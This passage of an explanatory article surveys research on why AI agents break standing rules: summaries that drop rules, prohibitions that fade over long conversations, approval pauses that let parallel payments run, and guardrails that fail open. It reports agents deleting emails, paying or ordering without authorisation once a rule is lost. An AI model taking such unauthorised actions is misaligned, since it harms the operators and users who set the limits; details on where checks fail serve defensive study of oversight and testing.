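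Summaries that keep a rule might also be better in other ways, so this split alone doesn't prove that deletion causes the violations. Chen tested the cause directly on GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary. The model also broke no rules when it saw a full history of 5,900 tokens (about 4,400 words), so length alone didn't cause the violations, although that history is short for a working agent.

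Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company-specific rules but by only 6 for the general safety norms. Chen reports that the first increase was 8.3 times the second. That ratio is imprecise because the 6-point increase comes from about five violations in 84 sessions, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Models often refuse to disclose a social security number even without a rule against it, so their training can make up for a deleted rule. But general training would not tell a model that this company holds payments above $10,000. A safety test built only from general norms would therefore make compaction look almost harmless.

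### What decides whether the rule survives

To separate writing the summary from acting on it, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries in the five company-specific tasks.

| Violations (%) | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek writes the summary | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM writes the summary | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude writes the summary | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM had seemed immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Its earlier success came from writing summaries that kept the rule. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. The table supports the claim about the summariser better than the claim about the agent, since the violation rate on DeepSeek's summaries fell from 93% to 33% when Claude replaced DeepSeek as the agent. Each cell has only 15 sessions, so one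 session changes a rate by almost 7 percentage points.

As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

Some harnesses drop the oldest messages instead of summarising them, which led to violations in 38% of sessions. A method that always keeps the oldest turn led to none, but Chen's sessions open with the rule, so this method was bound to keep it. It would not protect a rule that a user added later in the session.

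The most useful result for operators is that compaction had no effect on violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the harness preserves. Compaction increased violations by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The payments agent reads its policy from a file, so its rule is in a tool's output.

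Santos-Grueiro found the same pattern without testing any model's behaviour. He took records of real agent runs on two public benchmarks, inserted a policy and replayed the process that assembles the text, varying how full the space for ordinary content was. The policy survived at every level when it was in protected system text. When it was an ordinary early message, the result depended on the method of managing the text. One method in the AutoGen framework lost the policy in 85% of cases when the space was half full and in all cases when it was 75% full. One method in OpenHands, a coding agent, kept the policy until the space was full and then lost it every time. Another OpenHands method replaced it with a weaker version at that point.

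The fullest of the original runs used about 11% of the space available, so the replay shows how policies get lost when space runs short, but not how often it does.

### Longer histories and real sessions

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and the tasks were artificial, with a forbidden request always coming after the compaction. Some of the effect carries over to software that people use. With summarising components from LangGraph and LangMem, two packages for building agents, violation rates on DeepSeek-V4 reached 65% and 95%, though each figure is based on 20 sessions.

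Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested much longer histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, with more ordinary summarising prompts. On average, the methods kept only 17% of the standing instructions the researchers inserted. History length was a large part of the problem. In one set of agent histories, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew, even though the summaries stayed about the same length. But most of the summarisers were fairly small open models, and the researchers had stitched many of the histories together from separate conversations. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

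Stronger models lose fewer rules, but they still lose some. Salle and colleagues had coding agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Later summaries are written from earlier ones, so a lost rule can't be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. This experiment can't show that the losses caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

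The same researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of the constraints, but it lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with only 6% of the requirements about what to build. Many safety rules are prohibitions, which are seldom needed in a summary of what the agent must do next.

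Losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told to. Over 100 sessions, it deleted none before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. So the agent broke the rule in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was lost, close to Chen's figure.

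Rates were very different in *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers deliberately left the rules out of summaries in simulated office and computing tasks. Across ten kinds of task, the agents took unauthorised actions in 62% of runs without the rules and in none when they could still see them. In a task close to the payments example, the agent placed an unauthorised binding order with a supplier in 80% of runs without the rule. In the four most failure-prone tasks, the rate was 87% when the summary omitted the rules and 0% when it kept them. The researchers chose what to omit, so these figures do not measure how often summarisers delete rules.

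Santos-Grueiro's behavioural test produced no unsafe proposals in 90 runs, but the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of them. Even with a true violation rate of 5%, 20 runs could easily include no violations. The tool descriptions also hinted at the policy in every run, and the final request was neutral, whereas Chen's was explicitly for the forbidden action. Agents seem to do the most harm after a policy is deleted when the forbidden action is the obvious next step and the text contains no other warning against it.

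The miss rate for demands that arrive after a compaction is roughly the share of rules lost multiplied by the share of lost rules that the agent breaks. If real coding agents lose 37% of prohibitions and break 40% of those they lose, they would miss about 15% of these demands. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so this estimate is only a rough illustration. It also leaves out how often demands arise after compaction, which none of these experiments measured.

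### Putting the rule back

Chen's fix, which he calls *Constraint Pinning*, keeps the rules in a separate store. After each compaction, the harness reinserts them word for word and checks that they are still in the text. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It still worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. The agents also completed 99% of similar but permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, so they weren't just refusing everything.

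Restoring the rule helped less in the email experiment. When the user restated the instruction straight after compaction, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as lose the rule, so the restored rule conflicts with the summary. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary turned "suggest deletions" into a job of deleting promotional email.

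Re-insertion also requires the harness to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a register, which the harness then attached to every summary. The register captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, and models then followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. But the register draws only on user messages, so it would miss the payments policy, which the agent read from a file.

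The stored rules may also be too long for the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro tested a harness that re-inserted the rules without checking their length. In 25 of 48 test cases designed to leave little space, it went ahead with an incomplete set. When he added a check that the whole set fitted, the harness failed closed in those 25 cases. He also recommends a separate check, outside the model, on the agent's actions, since re-inserting the rules can't guarantee that the model will obey them.

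### Rules that fade while still in the text

A model can also become less likely to follow a rule that is still in its context. The best-known experiment on this is *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026). In the title, an "omission constraint" is a prohibition, a rule that tells the model to leave something out, not a required rule that failed to trigger. A "commission constraint" is an instruction to include something.

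Gamage had models work through a simulated computer fault. At the second turn, the model opened a policy file with eight rules about the format of its replies. Three required something, such as quoting the incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a full incident report, and a program checked it against the rules. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. The conversations reached at most about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context limits, so the policy was still in context.

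Gamage recorded results for individual rules in four of the models. The table gives compliance at turns 5 and 25 in the version of the test without extra tool descriptions.

| Compliance (%) | No bullet points | No code blocks | Quote the incident number | End with an audit tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |
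| Nemotron 120B | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 43 → 87 |
| Gemma 4 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

At turn 16, Mistral quoted the incident number in every report but avoided bullet points in only 33% of them. An operator who monitored only the incident number would have missed the bullet-point failures.

The general claim has weaker support. Most of the fading comes from the ban on bullet points, and compliance with the three prohibitions not in the table never fell below 87%. Qwen broke one of the positive instructions, the audit tag, more than half the time from the start. Gemma showed no fading in this version.

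Gamage's explanation is that a growing text draws the model's attention away from the policy, but the experiment didn't measure attention. He acknowledges another possibility, that models copy their own earlier replies. Each reply with the incident number gives the model an example to follow, while obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example. Once the model has used bullet points, it can copy those too. The experiment also doesn't show that models would stop following a rule such as "never reveal a password" at the same rate. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but reports no trials of this.

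Other studies have found less fading, or fading that depends on how the rules are given. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), seven models gave an acceptable answer that also obeyed an earlier rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Most of the failures came from one model. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with longer conversations, found a steadier decline. Accuracy fell by up to 12% over 50 turns in the simpler tests, including one with a single rule from the start, and by 27% on average when rules were added or replaced at random points. An agent whose users keep changing its instructions is probably at greater risk than one with a fixed policy.

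### Many instructions at once

A model might follow each rule less reliably when the list of rules is long, even in a short conversation. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best models included only 68% of them, and models tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list.

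That limit is out of date for the strongest models. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The older models performed much as before, but newer ones were perfect or nearly perfect at 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

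The test provides little evidence about safety rules, though, because every instruction applies to the same report and asks for one exact word, so the model never has to work out whether a rule applies. A payment rule may not apply to 200 invoices and then apply to one whose amount may be in another currency. High average accuracy can also hide misses. If a model follows each of 500 instructions 99% of the time, it will miss five per report on average.

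### Telling deletion from fading

Deletion and fading can look the same to an operator, since in both cases an agent stops following a rule it used to follow. Only deletion is a presence failure, because a rule that fades with its text intact is still in force and the model has received it.

Zhu and Yuan's experiment supports this distinction. They made two copies of each conversation at the same point. In one copy, they asked the model to state the rule, and in the other, they gave it a task to which the rule applied. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule correctly but didn't follow it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes another benchmark, DriftBench, which counts such cases as "knows-but-violates".

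Deleting a rule from the context and failing to apply a rule that is still there are failures that need different repairs, even if the rule has no influence in either case. A larger context window or a better summary can prevent deletion, but neither will help much if the model already has the rule and doesn't apply it. A model's ability to state a rule doesn't prove that the rule played any part in its decision, because the question draws attention to the rule.

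Fading is harder to classify because the model must both recognise the event and block it, whereas with a coded rule separate parts of the program do these jobs. If the model's recorded reasoning mentions that the $14,000 payment needs approval and the model pays anyway, this is an action failure. If the model mentions the rule but wrongly decides that an exemption applies, this is a precedence failure. If the reasoning never connects the payment with the rule, recognition failure is the best provisional label, although a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its decision.

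The operator can tell whether the rule was present only by keeping the exact text sent to the model for that call. An ordinary conversation log isn't enough, because it still shows the agent opening the policy file that morning even if the harness had discarded the policy by the time the invoice arrived. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the harness record two lists for every call, the policies that should apply and the policies actually in the text. A difference between the lists reveals a presence failure even on a day with no large payments.

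## Experiments on approval gates and monitors outside the model

Because a model can state a rule and still not apply it, many engineers put the rule in a separate program. To pay a supplier, for example, an agent writes a call to the payment tool with the supplier, amount and currency, and the harness then runs the tool. A check can run between those two steps. It reads the call, looks up any records the rule needs, and then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person to review. If the check refuses, the harness gives the model the reason in place of the tool's result, and the model can try something else.

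Context compaction doesn't affect a check outside the model, which works the same way on the forty-fifth invoice as on the first. But reach, recognition, precedence and action failures are all still possible, and the check can act only when there is a request to intercept. If a rule requires the agent to alert someone about a forged invoice and the agent does nothing, the check never runs.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weaknesses at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. For each place, one AI system read a description of the program's purpose, but not its code, and listed the checks it needed. Another listed the checks the code contained, and human reviewers went over the results. In 82% of places the code had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% had every check the description called for.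 The researchers screened out 83% of the gaps as posing no clear security threat, so a place with missing checks is not necessarily dangerous.

Some gaps were in safety checks. Skyvern, a browser agent, has a policy engine that can deny a click, but the code that performs the click never reads the denial, which is an action failure. STORM, which writes research articles, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

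### What an approval pause holds back

A finance manager who clicks "reject" expects that the payment has not gone out. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, turned this expectation into four guarantees:

- While a run waits for a decision, none of its gated actions takes place.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- When the run resumes, no action takes place twice.
- Once the operator has been told that a run is cancelled or timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

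No framework formally provides all these guarantees. Khan inferred them from the features' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its feature as pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests needed no language model because they concern how a framework schedules its work. Each test is a small workflow in which plain functions stand in for tools and log their actions. In the main test, one step has two parallel branches, one that asks for approval and one that performs an action. Khan decided in advance that an action logged during the pause for approval would count as a violation.

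All five frameworks that can pause before an action failed this test. They were LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The test does not apply to the sixth, CrewAI, because it asks for human input only after a tool has run.

Pausing for approval holds some actions back. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval, and recorded which actions ran while the approval was pending.

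| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Behind the approval, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |
| On a parallel branch, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |

An approval therefore pauses whatever comes after it, but not other work in the same step. Suppose the payments agent requests payments of $14,000 and $20,000 together, and an engineer has put an approval only on the branch for the first payment, expecting it to stop the whole run. The $20,000 payment goes out while the finance manager is still reviewing the $14,000 payment. This is a miss because the policy covers both payments, and a reach failure because the pause covered only one branch.

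Khan also found faults in how the frameworks resume and cancel runs. After an approval, both versions of LangGraph reran the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action placed before the pause happened twice. The other three frameworks with a pause kept the completed work and did not repeat it. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could still act after the caller had been told that the run was cancelled. A payments agent with these faults might pay an invoice twice, or pay it after someone had cancelled the run.

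### How often models trigger the leak

With a real model, the leak can occur only when the model requests a consequential action and something else in the same turn. Khan chose three tasks that tended to produce this pattern and ran each of four models on them 300 times, using LangGraph. The consequential action ran during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none.

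Every run with the parallel pattern leaked, so leak rates differed between models only because some produced the pattern more often than others. The test workflow also put the approval and the consequential action on separate branches. A workflow with the approval directly before the action should hold the action until it is approved, as the random workflows showed. The figure of 215 in 1,200 therefore does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

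On ordinary tasks, the models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. The models requested consequential actions in 71 of those turns and never combined one with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions at once in 9 of its 52 turns with such actions, and Claude did so in none of its 19.

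Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend on the task. When Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. But a search of public bug trackers found no report of an action running during an approval pause, although it found 13 reports of related failures. Operators may not notice when it happens. The models in these tests are well behind current ones, so their behavior is a poor guide to how often actions run during an approval pause now, though the scheduling fault itself doesn't depend on the model.

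### Making every action ask first

The simplest repair is to give up parallel actions, as the agent that comes with τ-bench does by keeping only the first tool call in each turn. Khan's repair, SoundGate, allows parallel actions but requires every tool to submit each action to a separate program before performing it. The tool proceeds only if the program returns "release". SoundGate holds actions that need approval and refuses any that a person has rejected, that have already happened, or that belong to a cancelled run. A parallel branch can still start early, but it cannot make a payment until SoundGate releases that action.

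When Khan routed the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, no action ran during a pause. In 20 customer-service sessions with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes the agent submitted and added about a millisecond to each.

The repair depends on complete mediation, meaning that every tool action must pass through SoundGate. If an engineer forgets to connect a tool, it acts unchecked without alerting anyone. Khan also tested a setup in which the operating system blocks every network connection except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere.

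SoundGate relies on the code that submits an action to attach a yes-or-no label for whether it needs approval, and immediately releases any new action labelled "no". If that code treats the £9,000 invoice as a small payment, the invoice goes through without a hold. The repair fixes the pause but doesn't fix failures to recognise that an action needs approval.

### A robot monitor with preset detection rates

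A robot can start a permitted movement and break a rule halfway through, for instance when someone walks up to it. A check before the movement can't catch this. Qin and colleagues therefore gave their simulated control layer a monitor that watched each action while it ran. The monitor missed 38.7% of violations overall and detected a person coming too close in only 24.8% of cases. Two comparison designs that checked actions only beforehand detected no violations during movement.

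These figures mostly reflect the simulation's settings, not how hard it is to recognise danger. For each violation, the monitor makes a random draw instead of interpreting camera images. The chance of detection equals a "sensitivity" that the researchers fixed at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the robot's environment. The four environments were equally common, so the average sensitivity was 0.6, close to the 61.3% of violations that the monitor detected. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the miss rate follows from this design. The experiment illustrates recognition failure but doesn't show how often a real monitor would fail.

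The monitor's design also contributes to the result for people. It responds to a nearby person only if its sensitivity is above 0.7, which is true in only one of the four environments, where robots share space with people. A 90% chance of detection in a quarter of cases gives an overall detection rate of 22.5%, close to the reported 24.8%.

How to classify the undetected cases depends on the rule's scope. If the robot must stop for people everywhere, the rule was switched off in three of the four environments, and most of the misses are presence failures. If it must stop only in shared spaces, a person anywhere else does not count as a demand, and the miss rate is closer to 10%. An engineer who treats all the undetected cases as recognition failures might spend months improving the person detector when the fix is to change a setting.

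The researchers also gave every environment the same sensitivity and varied that setting. Detection rose from 0% at a sensitivity of 0 to 46.9% at 0.6, 77.8% at 0.8 and 96.4% at 1. Part of the jump between 0.6 and 0.8 probably occurs because the monitor starts responding to people. Qin and colleagues defend the lower settings as a way to avoid false alarms, which is reasonable, but they report no false-alarm rate for the monitor, so the results don't show how many false alarms higher sensitivity adds.

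### Gates against silent policy violations

Reddy and colleagues tested their airline gates on real requests from a model, so the experiment's settings did not determine the results in advance. The booking tools in this benchmark carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o mini failed, the booking data ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

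The researchers added four gates that each compare a proposed change with the booking records. They audited the gates' decisions across several runs, counting a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include that change.

| What the gate blocks | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
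| Baggage changes that break the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With the gates, the agent completed 42.0% of 250 runs, up from 29.6% without them. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates raised task success, although safety checks often lower it. The likely reason is that a forbidden change ruins the booking, whereas after a refusal the agent knows the reason and can try again. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, the completion rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, so this stronger model was still attempting changes that the policy forbids.

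The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks (out of 50) in which a gate fired at least once. The success rate on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

The gates did not fire on those 24 tasks, but it is unclear whether they missed any violations, because Reddy and colleagues counted only correct and mistaken blocks. Their audit therefore gives each gate's precision but not its miss rate. On another benchmark, a gate never fired in 200 test entries, and that result is easier to interpret. The tools there usually return an error for a bad request, which left the gate nothing to catch.

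Fixed code can be consistently wrong. Of the baggage gate's 42 blocks, 40 stopped a change that the reference solution makes. Correct blocks can also fail to produce a good outcome. In one task, the agent kept making requests that a gate correctly refused, and it failed all five attempts. The researchers credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the overall gain, but the evidence is mixed, because removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 percentage points.

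In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails that use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge each proposed tool call. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. Without guardrails, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With them, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed, so mistaken interventions were rare, at about 0.5%.

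The remaining 121 failures can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because a task could fail even when the guardrails caught the error. The guardrails may have missed the error, or they may have caught it but the agent couldn't correct it. They may also have blocked the action and alerted a person, which a safety rule might require even though the task stays unfinished. Many of the errors had nothing to do with safety, such as a date in the wrong format. The agent's most common error, at 46% of failures, was leaving out a tool call that the task needed. One guardrail looks for such omissions, but it runs only when the agent proposes another call, so it doesn't run if the agent skips the last required step and answers the user instead.

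### When the check itself is down

Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open. If a gate crashes, the harness records the error and lets the change go ahead, so a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. Weng and colleagues likewise found that 30 of their 40 agents had code that treats an invalid reply or a failure as acceptable.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy check that asks a model whether to allow a proposed action, deny it or refer it to the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code returns "allow". Two later guards would stop the action if the check reported an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead. A chain of safeguards can fail closed only if every part of it passes errors on.

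The payments agent makes 5,000 payments a month, 40 of them above $10,000. Suppose the check is down 1% of the time, at random. If it fails open, an average of 0.4 large payments a month go out without approval, or about one every two and a half months. If it fails closed, it delays 50 payments a month, nearly all of them small. Failing closed is the better choice if one unapproved large payment does more harm than 125 delayed payments. This is probably true for supplier invoices that can wait an hour.

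Robots are a harder case. Qin and colleagues' control layer halts all actions if the layer itself breaks, and they warn that halting may cause failures when timing matters. For example, an arm that freezes while holding something heavy over a workbench is not obviously safer than one that finishes the movement.

Some design choices make failing closed less disruptive. Khan applies SoundGate only to actions that change the outside world, so an agent can keep reading records while a payment waits. If nobody answers an approval request within a set time, a small companion program can reject it, so the operator gets a refusal instead of a payment that hangs indefinitely. Khan also ran three linked copies of SoundGate and killed the leading one. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action the first had released. If backups like these cut the payments check's downtime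 from 1% to 0.1%, failing closed would delay 5 payments a month instead of 50.

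## Estimating missed activations with planted tests and samples

To measure a live rule's miss rate, an operator needs to know how many demands occurred, including those nobody noticed. Operators normally have no complete list of demands, because a program that could produce one would itself be a better rule. They can instead estimate the rate by creating test demands, checking a sample of the events on which the rule did not fire, or comparing the rule with a second detector.

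### Dangerous orders for fictitious patients

A planted test is an artificial demand that someone sends through a live system to see whether the rule fires. The company with the payments agent could submit a $14,000 invoice from a made-up supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, so a miss costs almost nothing. The company knows how many demands it planted, so it can calculate a miss rate for them.

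US hospitals have used planted tests since 2009. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's computer system should warn of dangers such as an allergy or an overdose. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, tests these warnings as part of a voluntary yearly survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A hospital downloads a set of fictitious patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its real record system. A clinician orders drugs for them that could cause serious harm and records any warning or block that appears. Experts based almost all of these orders on real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that produce a correct warning, leaving out drugs that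 the hospital doesn't offer.

A system that warned about every order would score 100%, so the test includes control orders that should produce no warning. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these or take longer than six hours to finish the test. It also audits hospitals and doesn't tell them which dangerous orders they missed, except for potentially fatal ones (Holmgren and Bates, 2021, *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*). This makes it harder for a hospital to fix only the orders on the test.

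Classen and colleagues analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals.

| Dangerous orders that produced a warning (mean) | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as age and laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug allergies only | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsafe with the patient's diagnosis only | 20.4% | 33.2% |

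In 2018, the average hospital's system failed to warn about 34% of the dangerous test orders. That figure includes orders for which a hospital had never adopted a rule, such as one about risky drugs for older patients. Those are gaps in policy rather than rules that failed to trigger, so the figure isn't quite a miss rate. The average for all US hospitals was probably worse, because hospitals volunteer for the survey and the researchers kept the higher score when a hospital took the test twice in a year.

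*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) examined how much depends on local settings. Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug warnings, scored 94% when tested with every warning switched on. Hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%. For drugs that are risky for older patients, the database scored 100%, while the hospitals averaged 22%. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span.

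Hospitals can turn off types of warning or raise their thresholds, often to spare doctors constant interruptions. If a hospital turns off a warning that its policy still requires, the result is a presence failure. Settings vary even within one organisation. In the 2024 test, 16 hospitals in one health system scored between 26% and 89%, although they used the same vendors for their record software and drug database.

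The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met the group's standard for ordering systems in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. According to the group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital's system has to warn about only 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can meet the standard while its system misses 40% of them.

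Government auditors have also begun to plant tests in AI systems. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in covert tests, four popular chatbots all gave information that could help someone plan an attack.

### When planted demands are too easy

A planted test measures the miss rate on planted demands, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. Suppose the payment check misses 2% of large invoices in dollars and 80% of those in other currencies. If the company plants only dollar invoices, it will measure a miss rate of about 2%. If a quarter of its real large invoices are in other currencies, its true miss rate is 21.5%. The company could also plant invoices in other currencies, but only if someone has thought of currency as a possible problem.

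Planted records also tend to be complete. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep patients' pregnancy status up to date, and an alert about drugs that harm a fetus can't fire if the pregnancy isn't in the record. A fictitious patient whose pregnancy is recorded would trigger the alert every time.

*Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with missing data in an AI-driven alert at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. An algorithm sorts sepsis patients into four groups by their vital signs, and the alert suggests a different intravenous fluid for some patients in one group. The team created 15 test patients, 2 who should trigger the alert and 13 who shouldn't, and the alert behaved correctly for all of them. The team also ran the algorithm silently on 25 randomly selected real cases. In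 4 of these, vital signs were missing, and the software had treated the missing values as zeros and classified the patient anyway. None of the 15 test patients covered missing data. The team corrected the fault before the trial began, and the next 25 real cases were all classified correctly.

Planted tests cover only the routes that the tester uses. The Emory alert can't fire when a doctor orders fluids aloud in an emergency, and test orders typed into the computer wouldn't reveal that. Likewise, planting a $14,000 invoice on the bank-transfer route doesn't test the card portal.

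People judged on a test may also improve their scores more than the protection it is meant to measure. Holmgren and Bates compared hospitals just below and just above the cutoff for the top rating in 2017. Those just below improved by 8.4 percentage points more the following year (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8), but the gain was statistically significant only for basic checks. As far as the researchers could tell, the hospitals didn't achieve this by adding needless alerts. Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, told Becker's Hospital Review, in *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?*, that "hopefully" the systems also catch errors that could harm real patients. Classen and colleagues cite some supporting evidence, a 2013 study in which hospitals with higher scores had fewer preventable drug injuries. But hospitals that configure their warnings well may also be more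 careful in other ways.

### Sampling events on which the rule did not fire

Random sampling uses real events, so it avoids the problem of artificial demands. Suppose a rule checks 1,000,000 events and fires on 2,000. Reviewers find that 1,800 of these were correct and 200 were false alarms. The rule did not fire on the other 998,000, the silent events. Nearly all of them are harmless, but some are misses.

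Reviewers can't read 998,000 events, so they draw 3,000 at random and find 3 misses, or 0.1%. If the same share holds for all the silent events, there are about 998 misses. The miss rate is then

998 / (998 + 1,800) ≈ 36%

The rule was right on 99.9% of the silent events the reviewers read, but demands are so rare that the remaining 0.1% of silent events make up more than a third of all demands.

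The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on only three misses. A different random sample could easily have contained one or six. The table gives 95% intervals for this sample and a much larger one, and an upper limit for a sample with no misses.

| Silent events sampled | Misses found | Estimated total misses | Plausible total | Plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 998 | 206 to 2,914 | 10% to 62% |
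| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | up to about 1,000 | up to 36% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 998 | 812 to 1,214 | 31% to 40% |

The middle row is the easiest to misread. If 998 misses were hidden among the silent events, a random sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. In general, when a sample of n events contains no misses, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, discusses the same problem in searches for legal documents, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search missed. He warns that a small sample with no relevant documents gives a misleading impression that the search found everything.

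Reviewing 100,000 events by hand would be very expensive, but language models have made samples of this size practical. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates the share of each day's views that goes to content that breaks a policy. In typical setups, a language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy area. Estimating a miss rate would use the same sampling method but would also require a count of the violations that Pinterest's rules stopped.

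Pinterest also samples more heavily where violations are likely. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. The estimate stays unbiased because items that were more likely to be chosen count for less. For the same number of labels, this sampling method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

Risk scores help less with misses that look harmless. Suppose 800 of the 998 misses are among the 20,000 silent events with the highest risk scores. A random 1,500 of those events would contain about 60 misses, enough for a good estimate of the 800. Another 1,500 from the remaining 978,000 would probably contain none, a result consistent with almost 2,000 misses there. Relying too heavily on the scores can also make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score narrowed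 the confidence interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did.

### Errors in the labels

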